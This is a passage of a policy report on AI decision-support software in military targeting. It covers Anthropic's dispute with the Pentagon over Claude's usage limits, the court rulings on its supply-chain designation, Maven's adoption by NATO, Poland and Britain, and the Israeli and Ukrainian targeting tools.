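In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production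 Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Those threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. The war began on 28 February, while Claude was still running inside Maven. In September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

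Neither limit would have protected the school in Minab. Both left Anthropic's customer free to use Claude to propose targets as long as a person approved them, and Amodei said that the company had never objected to any particular military operation. The limit on autonomous warfare has the same gap as Directive 3000.09. It applies when a machine attacks by itself, but doesn't specify how carefully a person must check a machine's recommendations.

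### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon used two different laws against Anthropic, and the company had to challenge them in separate courts.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2–1 |
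| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether Anthropic was a risk | No, nothing suggested it would sabotage Claude | Yes, because it could alter how Claude works, whatever its motive |

In California the government withdrew its main technical argument, that Anthropic had a back door into Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The judge agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but ruled that it could not punish a company for its opinions.

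The appeals court focused instead on future versions of Claude. It reasoned that even without a back door, Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the ruling as saying that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant the 2018 law for saboteurs, not for a contractor that openly enforced its terms.

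One of the Pentagon's stated concerns was that Anthropic might make its software stop working. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad, though the company suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Pakistan had a similar worry when it suspected that an American nuclear lock might contain a kill switch. Unlike a lock, AI software needs frequent updates, so a buyer that distrusts its supplier must either keep relying on it or use an old version.

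For now the designation under the 2018 law stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because that court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

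### Other companies' terms

OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. CSIS reports these agreements but not their terms. Hegseth's January order requires the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, and he told Anthropic that no other supplier had raised the same concerns. The new contracts therefore probably contain the clause, though a company might have negotiated extra wording.

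Under the clause, developers could still train a model to refuse some tasks, or keep it on their own servers and monitor how customers use it. But the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law makes such measures riskier for a supplier, because it counts the ability to alter or deny a product's function as a risk even when the supplier means well. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

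Competition weakens suppliers further. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the military had depended on a single AI company and would never do so again. With several models ready for use, the military can replace any supplier whose terms it dislikes. Buyers of armed drones gained the same freedom once China and Turkey began to compete with the United States.

### Who should set the limits

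The government bases its case on authority and the need for certainty in war. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a budget or change a law, but neither chooses the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful uses. A commander whose plan depends on the system cannot stop during a battle to ask the supplier what its contract means.

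Anthropic's case rests mainly on its engineers' experience testing Claude and their knowledge of how it fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits reflected this experience and did not second-guess its military expertise. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. An engine maker can likewise refuse to certify an engine for a certain altitude without claiming authority over the air force.

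That argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Testing can show that a model makes too many mistakes to attack without supervision, and better models could remove the objection. The surveillance limit rests partly on a judgement about what a democracy should permit. Testing cannot settle that, and elected lawmakers have a better claim to decide it. But the government's standard of "any lawful use" is a sufficient limit only if the law covers the use, and no American rule specifies how long or how carefully an officer must review a target that software has proposed.

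Rosen and Anderson-Samways would fill that gap with public rules that apply no matter which company supplies the model. They want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support software and to name one person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, and the software would keep records that investigators could read. Lawyers would review the tools as means or methods of warfare.

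The extra work would be considerable but not prohibitive. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each target at each of five stages, reviewing 1,000 targets a day would take 50,000 minutes, or about 833 hours. That would require 70 people on 12-hour shifts, more than three times the size of the Scarlet Dragon cell but a small fraction of the size of the 2003 targeting cell.

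## Maven among US allies

Pentagon rules apply only to American forces, so an ally that obtains Maven must decide for itself how carefully its officers will check the software's suggestions. NATO, Poland and Britain have each made a different kind of deal with Palantir.

### Three deals

NATO's communications agency finalised its purchase of Maven on 25 March 2025 and did not disclose the price. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported that Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, would start using the system within 30 days. NATO listed "intelligence fusion and targeting" among the intended uses, according to DefenseScoop.

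The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). The agency confirmed that it met all of the command's requirements, and a separate board cleared it to run on NATO's classified network. Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs the programme, said the clearance covers exercises, missions and everything else. NATO's version now has more than 10,000 users. All 32 members have access to it, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*.

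Poland signed its contract on 27 November 2026. It will pay about $300 million for five years' use of Maven, under the codename Saturn. Weeks (2026), in *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software*, quotes the defence ministry's assurance that the software will run inside the military's closed infrastructure. Palantir will have no access to the data or encryption keys, and no remote access to the system. Świerczyński (2026), in *Czar czy czort?* ("Charm or devil?"), calls the deal a "subscription". The army had studied Maven for three years. It has also been trying to build its own system, but Świerczyński thinks it could not have caught up with Maven within a few years.

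Britain's arrangement is less definite. In September 2025 its government announced a partnership with Palantir to develop AI for military decision-making and targeting. The two sides identified opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years, according to *Project Maven*, an online encyclopedia article. That figure is an upper limit on possible work, so it can't be compared directly with Poland's price for one product. As a NATO member, Britain also has access to the alliance's version of Maven.

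### What a coalition could use it for

CSET's *Coalition Operations* (September 2026), by Emelia Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn, examines four uses of decision-support software for countries that fight together, with Maven as the main example. It describes what the software would improve and what stands in its way. This method is well suited to finding obstacles, but it doesn't measure how often a coalition using Maven would hit the wrong target.

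Maven's uses include a shared map of the battlefield and support for coalition targeting decisions. The software could also speed up foreign disclosure, the process of deciding which of a country's secrets an ally may see, and it could translate between languages. Language barriers have contributed to near-fatal incidents in the field.

The study also describes how coalitions keep track of national caveats, the limits that each country places on what its forces may do within a coalition. Staff record them in "enormous spreadsheets". Suppose that a Polish drone finds the rocket launcher beside the clinic, and a British battery is within range. Staff have to look up whether Britain lets its battery fire that close to a clinic, and whether Poland lets allies use its video for a strike. If each of 32 members had a separate rule for ten kinds of target and four kinds of weapon, the spreadsheet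 would need

32 × 10 × 4 = 1,280 entries,

and somebody would have to update them whenever a government changed its mind.

Probasco and colleagues found advantages in all four uses and concluded that the main obstacles were political or bureaucratic. Governments restrict what they share, follow different cybersecurity standards, and don't always trust their partners or the software.

### What accreditation checks

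NATO overcame one of these obstacles, security accreditation, unusually fast. Accreditation can take 18 months on US networks, but CSET found that NATO's Maven got its initial accreditation in six months and full approval in a year. Comparing six months with 18 probably overstates the gap, because the six months cover only the initial stage and 18 months may not be typical of the American process.

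Security accreditation is a decision that a system protects information well enough to run on a particular network. Assessors examine who can log in, how the system guards its data and whether an intruder could alter it. They don't check how often the software mislabels farm trucks as rocket launchers, or whether an attack beside a clinic would be lawful. A secure network would have protected the outdated label on the school in Minab just as well as a correct one. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that the commercial models inside such systems may not have been tested enough for reliability, and that outdated data can pass straight through to users.

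NATO tested Maven in several military exercises, which can measure accuracy. But in Steadfast Deterrence 2026, Maven automated the scripting of events and the opposing force's responses, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre. Those functions help staff run an exercise but provide little evidence of how well the software recognises targets.

The version that the board accredited will also keep changing. NATO's Maven can run any AI model, and members' own staff can build applications on it. They had built just under 50 by the middle of 2026, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, and David expected to have hundreds of builders by the end of the year. If 200 people each finished one application a year, testers would have about four a week to check. NATO has some of the structures needed for this. The slides of a talk by the command's chief data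 officer, *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research* (Gustave, 2026), describe a review board for data and AI and a framework for certification standards, but they give no test results for Maven.

Poland's checks before its purchase had a similar emphasis. The intelligence services examined Palantir's products. The General Staff and other commands analysed what the forces needed and whether the software would work with NATO's headquarters, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował* (2026) ("The Polish army is buying an American system. The ministry has decided"). These checks could show that the software was secure, useful and compatible, but a buyer also needs to know how often it is wrong.

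CSET's *In applying AI to military decision-making, the IP4 should learn from NATO* (2026) recommends that Australia, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand learn from NATO's rapid adoption. If a country copied only the fast accreditation, it would know that its secrets were fairly safe, but not whether it could rely on the targets.

### What can travel inside the software

Some constraints can come built into the software, but an ally still has to switch them on and supply its own data. In the table, "possible" means that the American version or a related function suggests the software could provide the constraint.

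| Constraint | NATO's version | Poland's version |
|---|---|---|
| National caveats on data | Documented: "not for targeting" tags | Possible |
| National caveats on forces | Possible | Possible |
| Disclosure rules | Documented: access by identity and classification | Promised: Polish forces decide who sees what |
| Audit logs | Documented in part: a tool that traces data | Promised: a log of every operation |
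| No-strike data | Possible | Possible |
| Approval chain | Unknown | Promised only in general terms: a commander decides |

The best evidence concerns restrictions on data. A country that gives NATO an image may label it "not for targeting", and staff used to have to remember the restriction. Now they tag the image's metadata and the image never appears in the targeting workflow, "so you can't even make the mistake anymore", according to Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the programme's head of AI, in AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*.

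Of all the constraints on Maven, this tag is the most like a coded lock, because it works even when the user is careless. It also makes the restriction easier to keep, which in the adoption model lowers C, the cost of the constraint, without requiring anyone to value the constraint more. Someone still has to attach the tag correctly.

The tag could also do harm. If the newest picture of a building is a commercial image showing children in the yard, and the tag keeps that image out of the targeting workflow altogether, the analyst checking the target may see only an older picture. NATO could avoid this by letting analysts use restricted images to reject a target but not to propose one.

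Caveats on forces are harder to program, because a rule such as "no artillery near clinics" depends on the facts of each strike. Software could compare the rule with the weapon and the distance, then send the request to an officer from the country concerned. That might save a lot of time. If three countries each need ten minutes to consider a strike, asking them all at once instead of one after another cuts the total from 30 minutes to ten without shortening any country's review. The spreadsheets suggest that coalitions mostly don't work this way yet.

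The software handles disclosure rules more fully than any other constraint. According to CSIS, the American version has a portal that tracks disclosure policy, processes requests and automatically sends approved material to partners' networks, and a language model helps staff search the policies. NATO's version controls access based on a person's identity and the data's classification and other attributes. These rules exist to protect secrets, but they could also help or harm civilians. Faster disclosure might get an ally's warning about a school to the right person in time, while strict access controls might keep it from an analyst who needs it.

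Faisal (2026), in *Poland Signs $300 Million Palantir Deal*, reports Poland's promise that the system will record every operation and that the ministry's cyber incident team will monitor the records. Faisal writes for a small technology site, and the system is unproven in Polish service. A cyber team looks for intruders, but the same log could also show that an officer approved a target after eight seconds. It could do so only if it records how long a file was open and if the people investigating civilian harm are allowed to read it.

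Gustave shows NATO's version with a data lineage tool, which traces information back to its source. With such a tool, a planner could have seen how old the label on the Minab school was. The slides also describe models that fill gaps in members' data by estimating the missing values from past patterns, so NATO analysts will need the tool to distinguish these estimates from what people observed.

The American map can outline no-strike zones, so NATO and Poland could probably load their own no-strike lists. In their announcements, they focus on data security and speed and do not say whether they have done so.

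Least is known about who must approve strikes. David wants Maven to connect "a multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", in which one country's drone might find a target for another country's artillery. Someone has to decide which country must approve the strike and whether either can stop it. Lubecke told AFCEA that machines have to talk directly to one another and that "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping enough agency to change the outcome of a battle. He was describing data exchange in a future of autonomous warfare, not permission to fire, but his standard doesn't specify when a human has to get involved. The Polish ministry has been firmer, stressing that the final decision will always belong to a human commander, though this doesn't establish how much time or information the commander will have.

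### What the buyer has to add

Each adopter needs its own rules of engagement. Świerczyński describes a screen showing enemy forces in the forests along the Polish border. If Poland used Saturn to defend its own territory, many of the civilians near a target would be Poles, who vote and whose families would demand an explanation for a mistaken strike. On the theory that constraints last when the people who benefit from them have power in the adopting state, Poland has a stronger reason than most adopters to check its targets carefully, at least on its own side of the border.

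The office that acts as the Polish state's legal counsel approved the contract, Rzeczpospolita reports. Contract lawyers check whether the state is buying on sound terms. They do not carry out the weapon review that Article 36 requires of Poland but not of the United States. Poland therefore can't assume that the US government has done one, and if Buchan is right that the duty covers target-finding software, Poland must review Saturn itself.

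Trained staff are the most obvious need. An April 2025 guide from CSET recommends that commanders specify when, where and in what circumstances their staff may use decision-support software, and be ready to change its settings when conditions change. It also recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an official examination. An ally could easily copy this requirement on paper, but it would have little effect unless examiners failed people and commanders managed without them until they passed.

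David sees a different staffing problem. In his view, generals and admirals understand the need for AI, but a "frozen middle" of officers at his own level would like to stick with PowerPoint, which he calls dangerous thinking. Some of their resistance is probably just habit, with no safety benefit. But middle-ranking officers also run the existing checks and know which errors those checks catch, so NATO would do well to ask why they object before trying to overcome their resistance.

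Local test data may be the hardest to obtain. Poland needs trials in its own forests and snow, and its security terms will make the results harder to act on. Polish soldiers can't simply take a failing algorithm to the developers, as the Americans did at Scarlet Dragon, because the supplier isn't allowed to see their data or connect to their system. They will need their own engineers who can reproduce a fault and describe it without revealing secrets, or a set of test images they are willing to share.

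The same terms prevent Palantir from acting as a check on misuse. A company that can't see how its customer chooses targets can't enforce conditions on that choice, as Anthropic found with the Pentagon. Palantir keeps some leverage, because Poland will want updates during the five-year contract and may want to renew it. Whether the contract sets any conditions on targeting is unknown.

### Britain's safeguards and their critics

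Britain has more written safeguards than most adopters. It has its own AI principles and a directive for applying them, JSP 936, and its military doctrine includes both a legal adviser and a policy adviser in targeting. The dispute is about how far these documents control a fast-growing programme. The government's investment plan allocates over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030.

In *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) summarise the situation as "full integration, no brakes". They want the government to invest in mandatory testing and to be open about how it implements its policies. They argue that without such guardrails, rapid investment may undermine the security it is meant to provide. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) finds that secrecy, reliance on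 private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control.

The ministry's published position partly answers the critics. JSP 936 makes named senior officers responsible for AI, so they can't fairly claim that Britain has no safeguards. The head of the RAF has insisted that human involvement will always be needed, according to Forces News. But the critics mainly want testing that nobody can skip, with enough published for outsiders to see that it happened. An internal directive is a weak guarantee of that, because the ministry that wants the software also writes the directive and judges whether its staff have followed it. The ministry's record on openness doesn't help its case, since it has refused to release even the number of certain Reaper sorties.

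The ministry could be more open about its targeting tools without publishing error rates or other details that could help an enemy, such as a Russian crew trying to disguise a launcher. For each tool, it could state when the last independent test took place, whether the test covered operators as well as software, and whether the testers required any changes.

On 24 August 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. British forces will be able to train their AI on battlefield data, an advantage few other adopters have. If they set some of the data aside for testing, they can also measure how well a detector recognises real Russian vehicles under real camouflage. The results would be most useful for a war in eastern Europe and less useful for the Middle East, where vehicles and civilians' habits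 are different.

A month later Burnham announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States, partly to help the two countries' forces work together. Cole and Wilkinson report that some British policymakers worry about relying on an untrustworthy ally, and that people in Westminster talk of a "kill switch". Gradual pressure to match American speed may matter more for targeting. If a British cell takes ten minutes over a target and the American cell beside it takes one, the British officers will feel they have to keep up, whatever their own doctrine requires.

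### Why some Europeans want something else

*Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve et al., 2026) reported in November 2026 that European defence ministries were trying to rely less on Palantir and on American technology in general. Germany, France and Switzerland have been moving Palantir away from sensitive data, according to *Dane polskiej armii w amerykańskich rękach?* ("Polish army data in American hands?"; Stankiewicz, 2026). The Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative within two years, preferably from European contractors. France has tested its own AI command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise. General Patrick Justel, the deputy chief of the French army staff, presented it as a response to Maven and asked whether France should adopt the American system "blindly".

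One motive is fear for the data. In Poland, protesters marched to the presidential palace in early November to demand an independent public audit of the risks and a parliamentary debate before the ministry signed. Another motive is fear of being cut off. CSET found that the US government's actions against Anthropic had deepened allies' doubts about American suppliers when they were already less sure of American support. An ally with no say in a dispute between the Pentagon and a company could lose a tool because of it.

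David replies that critics have misunderstood the arrangement. He says NATO owns its data, keeps it on its own servers and controls every software update, which he calls "full sovereignty". The alliance had also deployed language models from the French company Mistral and from Meta, so it may have lost nothing when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. This is a good answer to fears of spying and a sudden shutdown, but it is less convincing about long-term dependence. NATO can refuse an update, but Palantir's engineers still provide the software, so refusing for long would leave the alliance with an ageing system.

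Hardly any of this argument is about how officers check targets, so switching to a "sovereign" national system would not by itself loosen or tighten constraints.

 It would change who writes the constraints and who pays for them.

A state that builds its own system could constrain it more tightly. It can inspect the code, set a minimum review time that suits its own law, and hold back an update until its testers approve it. It would also lose few known protections by leaving Palantir, since the conditions that American suppliers once attached to military AI have been disappearing. A parliament that forces its army to change suppliers may ask for test results too.

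The risk of looser constraints comes from haste and scarce resources. A newcomer has to match a product that American forces have been improving for years, and its officers will compare the two mainly on speed. It has fewer users to find faults and less data to test with. A developer in that position may leave audit logs and no-strike displays for a later version.

Which of these happens probably depends on how the state already handles targeting. A force with experienced lawyers and independent testers would build their work into a national system. If it lacked those staff, it would have no American defaults to fall back on. The Dutch two-year deadline leaves little time to hire lawyers and testers.

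Constraints that several countries share can also be lost when data moves between their systems. NATO's "not for targeting" tag protects an image only in software that enforces the tag. If NATO sent the image to a French headquarters that used Arcadia, Arcadia would have to recognise the tag and hide the image in the same way. NATO's standardisation agreements, which David's team is pursuing for Maven, could require this of every national system. Until they do, staff who receive the image will have to remember the restriction themselves.

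## AI targeting tools from other sources

NATO, Poland and Britain started from American software. Israel and Ukraine wrote much of their own, and China is developing its own, so American rules on targeting software don't bind those three countries. Any constraints have to come from their own laws, orders and habits.

### Gospel and Lavender

Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence branch, debated whether to hire a company such as Palantir but decided to build its own tools, according to The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the tools in 2024. One of them, Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), proposes buildings, tunnels and other objects as targets. It uses hundreds of algorithms to search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging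 when it buried rockets. Aviv Kohavi, a retired chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the software produced 100 a day.

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reports that the Lavender program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The model learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for people who resembled them. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise a person's score. Officers chose the score above which someone became a potential target. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when that person had gone home.

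The military describes both tools more modestly. According to IDF (2024), a statement the Israel Defense Forces updated in October 2026, Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research, and Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence. An entry in Lavender is not enough to make someone a target. An analyst has to assess the evidence, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike after weighing the civilian harm expected from that attack.

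Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the military and its critics both describe software that gathers data for people to examine. They disagree about how much those people examined the data.

### Which claims have independent support

Before the war, Israeli intelligence officers followed a long procedure to add a person to the target list. They cross-checked the evidence that he was a senior militant, found his address and worked out when he was at home. On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took some 250 hostages. The army then made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank.

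About two weeks later, according to +972 Magazine, officers checked a sample of several hundred people named by Lavender and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. From then on, the army told staff to treat Lavender's output almost as an order. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, just to check that the target was a man.

The Guardian published the same six officers' testimony, so its report adds no independent support. The Post and the New York Times later conducted their own interviews for separate investigations, though some of their anonymous sources may be among the original six. The Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials and on dozens of military records.

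| Claim in +972 Magazine | Support from other reporting | Military's response |
|---|---|---|
| Staff accepted Lavender's names without further checks | Partial: three officers told Kingsley that some units did | Never policy; superiors would have overruled it |
| Staff checked only that the target was male | Partial: one person told The Washington Post that this happened "at certain times" | An analyst must examine every target independently |
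| Checks took about 20 seconds | Weak: the Post reports three minutes to five hours | Same |
| The army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Strong: Kingsley reports an order allowing up to 20 per strike | The rules changed but stayed lawful |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | None | There was no "kill list" |
| Lavender was right 90 percent of the time | None | Lavender's data is regularly verified |

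The reported checking times may all be accurate, because at least eight officers told Kingsley that verification varied from unit to unit. Some officers confirmed someone as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. The Post found that analysts had needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a name from Lavender, and that the army cut this to one at the start of the war. Some poorly trained soldiers then skipped even that. There is good enough evidence for both the formal rule and the shortcut that the military's written procedure can't be assumed to describe what every unit did.

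### The 90 percent sample

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10 percent of them, it wrongly marked 3,700. That figure is uncertain because the error rate comes from a sample. If the officers checked 300 names, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people wrongly marked.

The bigger problem is that officers kept changing the cut-off score. One told +972 Magazine that they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that the software then flagged civil defence workers and police officers. A sample taken at a high threshold cannot show how accurate the tool is at a lower one, so the army needed a new test after each significant change. None of the officers described such a test. A source who worked with the data scientists said the training data was also flawed. It included employees of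 Hamas's internal security ministry, whom the source did not consider militants, so the model learned to flag people who communicated like civilians.

The officer who described the 20-second checks also defended the tool, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is serious because grieving and exhausted people also make mistakes, but automation bias weakens it. To settle the question, the army would have to compare Lavender's error rate with that of analysts working under the same pressure, and it has published neither.

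The shortest checks were not forced on the army by a lack of staff. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the targeting centre early in the war. Ten minutes for each of 37,000 names comes to

37,000 × 10 / 60 ≈ 6,170 hours,

or about 21 hours for each of the 300, less than two 12-hour shifts. Those soldiers also had Gospel's proposals to review, and some were surely not analysts, so the real burden would have been heavier. But five hours per name, the longest time the Post reports, would have taken each soldier more than 50 shifts. The army could have afforded a short, genuine check of everyone on the list, though not the thorough one it had once given to senior commanders.

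### Software or rules of engagement

The strongest evidence that the rules mattered more than the software is that the rules changed first. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the high command authorised mid-ranking officers to strike thousands of low-ranking fighters and minor sites, and to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The officers who spoke to +972 said the wholesale acceptance of Lavender's names began about two weeks later. Kingsley reports that in earlier conflicts officers had often approved strikes only when they expected no civilian deaths, and could rarely risk ten or more. An American general who helped run the air war against Islamic State said the usual limit for a low-level commander was zero, and that a strike risking 15 civilians needed permission from the head of Central Command.

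The change in rules also affected people whom Israel had known about for years and did not need Lavender to identify. In 2014 the air force targeted the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad. Officers telephoned two neighbours, then dropped a small projectile on the roof as a warning, and everybody escaped. The order of 7 October made roof warnings optional, and in October 2023 the air force gave no warning before it struck a house he was visiting. The bomb killed him and 20 members of his family, according to his brother.

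Israel had already used Gospel in its 11-day war with Hamas in 2021, when stricter limits applied. The number of deadly strikes rose sharply only after the rules changed. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites Airwars' count of 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as the group had recorded in any comparable period anywhere.

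Still, the order could not have had the same effect without software. Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants, so its officers did not know who most of them were, and the air force used up much of its list of vetted targets within days. It attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, according to official figures cited by Nadibaidze and colleagues. The rules allowed strikes on tens of thousands of people, and the software supplied names and addresses quickly enough for the air force to carry them out. Lavender's cut-off score also effectively served as a rule of engagement, because lowering it by a few points exposed thousands more people to attack. Relatively junior officers could make such choices. One said he had added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

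Software also affected the estimates of civilian harm. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with its pre-war level to estimate how many residents remained. Officers then usually assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. Suppose 40 people lived in a building before the war and phone use in its sector has dropped to a quarter of the pre-war level. The estimate is 40 × 0.25 = 10 people, which is within a limit of 20. But if a power cut has disabled half of the phones still in the sector, the estimate should be 20, and relatives sheltering in the building could push the number much higher. From November 2023, American special-operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about this model. The Israeli military had little chance to correct the model from experience, because it rarely tried to count the civilians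 its strikes had killed.

The United States had no say over Israel's software, but it supplied many of the bombs. Some of the officers interviewed by +972 said American pressure was one reason the army stopped generating junior targets in bulk. Kingsley reports that from November, amid an international outcry and a shortage of ammunition, the army halved the number of civilians it would risk for a low-ranking militant who posed no immediate threat. It is impossible to say how much each of these factors contributed, but a munitions supplier can evidently put some pressure on a customer's targeting even when the customer writes its own targeting software.

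### What Israel has exported

There is no public record of Israel selling Gospel or Lavender, but it does sell related technology on a large scale. Israel National News' *Israel showcases combat-proven defense technology at major US exhibition* (2026) reports that Israel's defence exports reached a record of more than $19.2 billion, and that 19 Israeli companies took products including AI-powered surveillance to a US Army trade fair in October. Sellers use "combat-proven" to show buyers that a product worked in war, but the label doesn't specify the rules under which it was used. *Section 224 is already obsolete. Israel didn't wait*, an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, suggests that American soldiers will benefit from an Israeli unit's AI-assisted targeting, but an opinion article is weak evidence of a transfer.

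The method has spread much more openly. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 until after the October attack, spent a sabbatical at the US National Defense University in 2019 and wrote a book in English about combining people and AI. It was published under a pen name in 2021 and includes a short guide to building a "target machine" that could produce tens of thousands of targets. The book leaves the decision to attack to people, but calls them a "bottleneck" in approving targets. A foreign officer could learn from it how to build such a tool without seeing the two-source rule that analysts were supposed to follow.

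### Ukraine's software

Ukraine first developed its tools to aim a limited number of guns at a much larger army. Volunteers wrote many of the early programs. Kropyva does artillery calculations and shows enemy positions on a map. GIS Arta assigns each fire mission to a suitable gun, which earned it the nickname "Uber for artillery". Griselda collects reports from satellites, drones, social media and hacked Russian databases, and a Ukrainian minister said that information reaches its users within 28 seconds. Delta, which the defence ministry created with NATO partners, gives commanders a live map. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that some of these tools may be ordinary software that doesn't learn from data.

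Foreign companies provided part of the system from early on. Ukraine used Palantir's MetaConstellation to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* says this helped Ukraine strike Russian positions precisely during the liberation of Kherson in 2022. Whether Palantir set any conditions on how Ukraine chose its targets is not public.

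Almost nothing is known about how long Ukrainian officers review a proposed target or how often they reject one. There are reasons to expect some care, since most civilians near the front are Ukrainians, to whom the government is accountable, and Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I, which requires it to review new weapons. But Ukrainian officers are also under pressure to act quickly. Russia has its own software for extracting coordinates from drone video and calculating artillery fire, according to Grantland and colleagues, and in 2025 it began collecting battlefield data on a large scale. Waiting for a second opinion on a target may therefore give Russian artillery time to fire.

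### Testing in combat

War gives Ukraine's engineers a daily supply of real targets and camouflage, and an enemy who adapts, all of which peacetime armies lack. In July 2025 the government's defence-technology office, Brave1, invited foreign companies to send their products for trials at the front. The companies provide training by video, and Ukrainian units report on how the products performed.

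Such trials are good at showing whether a weapon hits what the operator aimed at, but much worse at revealing false alarms. If software marks a farmer's lorry as a target and the strike leaves only a burnt chassis, the video may look like another success. Counting such errors requires someone to visit the site or check the target against another source, which is seldom possible within range of Russian guns. A product tested in Ukraine can therefore have a good record of hits and an unknown rate of false alarms.

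Allies have begun to use what Ukraine has learned. Ukrainian teams have taken Delta to NATO exercises, and Britain can train models on Ukrainian battlefield data through its access to the Avengers AI Labs. The data's usefulness for testing depends on what it contains. If an archive holds 10,000 images of Russian military vehicles and none of civilian ones, testers can measure how many military vehicles a detector recognises but not how often it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. Ukraine could make its data much more valuable by including targets that operators rejected and strikes that turned out to be mistakes. Doing so would take some courage, because prosecutors might one day seek those records.

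Engineers who keep tuning a model for one front also risk making it worse in other settings, including places that were in its original training data, as Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*.

Visitors to Ukraine are most likely to bring home the practice of updating software and striking targets quickly, because they can see it working. Ukrainian skill in judging when a tool is wrong is harder to pass on. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that war zones spread practical know-how that published AI models can't provide. The argument concerns terrorists and criminals, but it should hold for armies too. An ally will learn which alerts Ukrainian crews ignore if its officers work beside them, but not if it only downloads the data.

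### China's statements and its research

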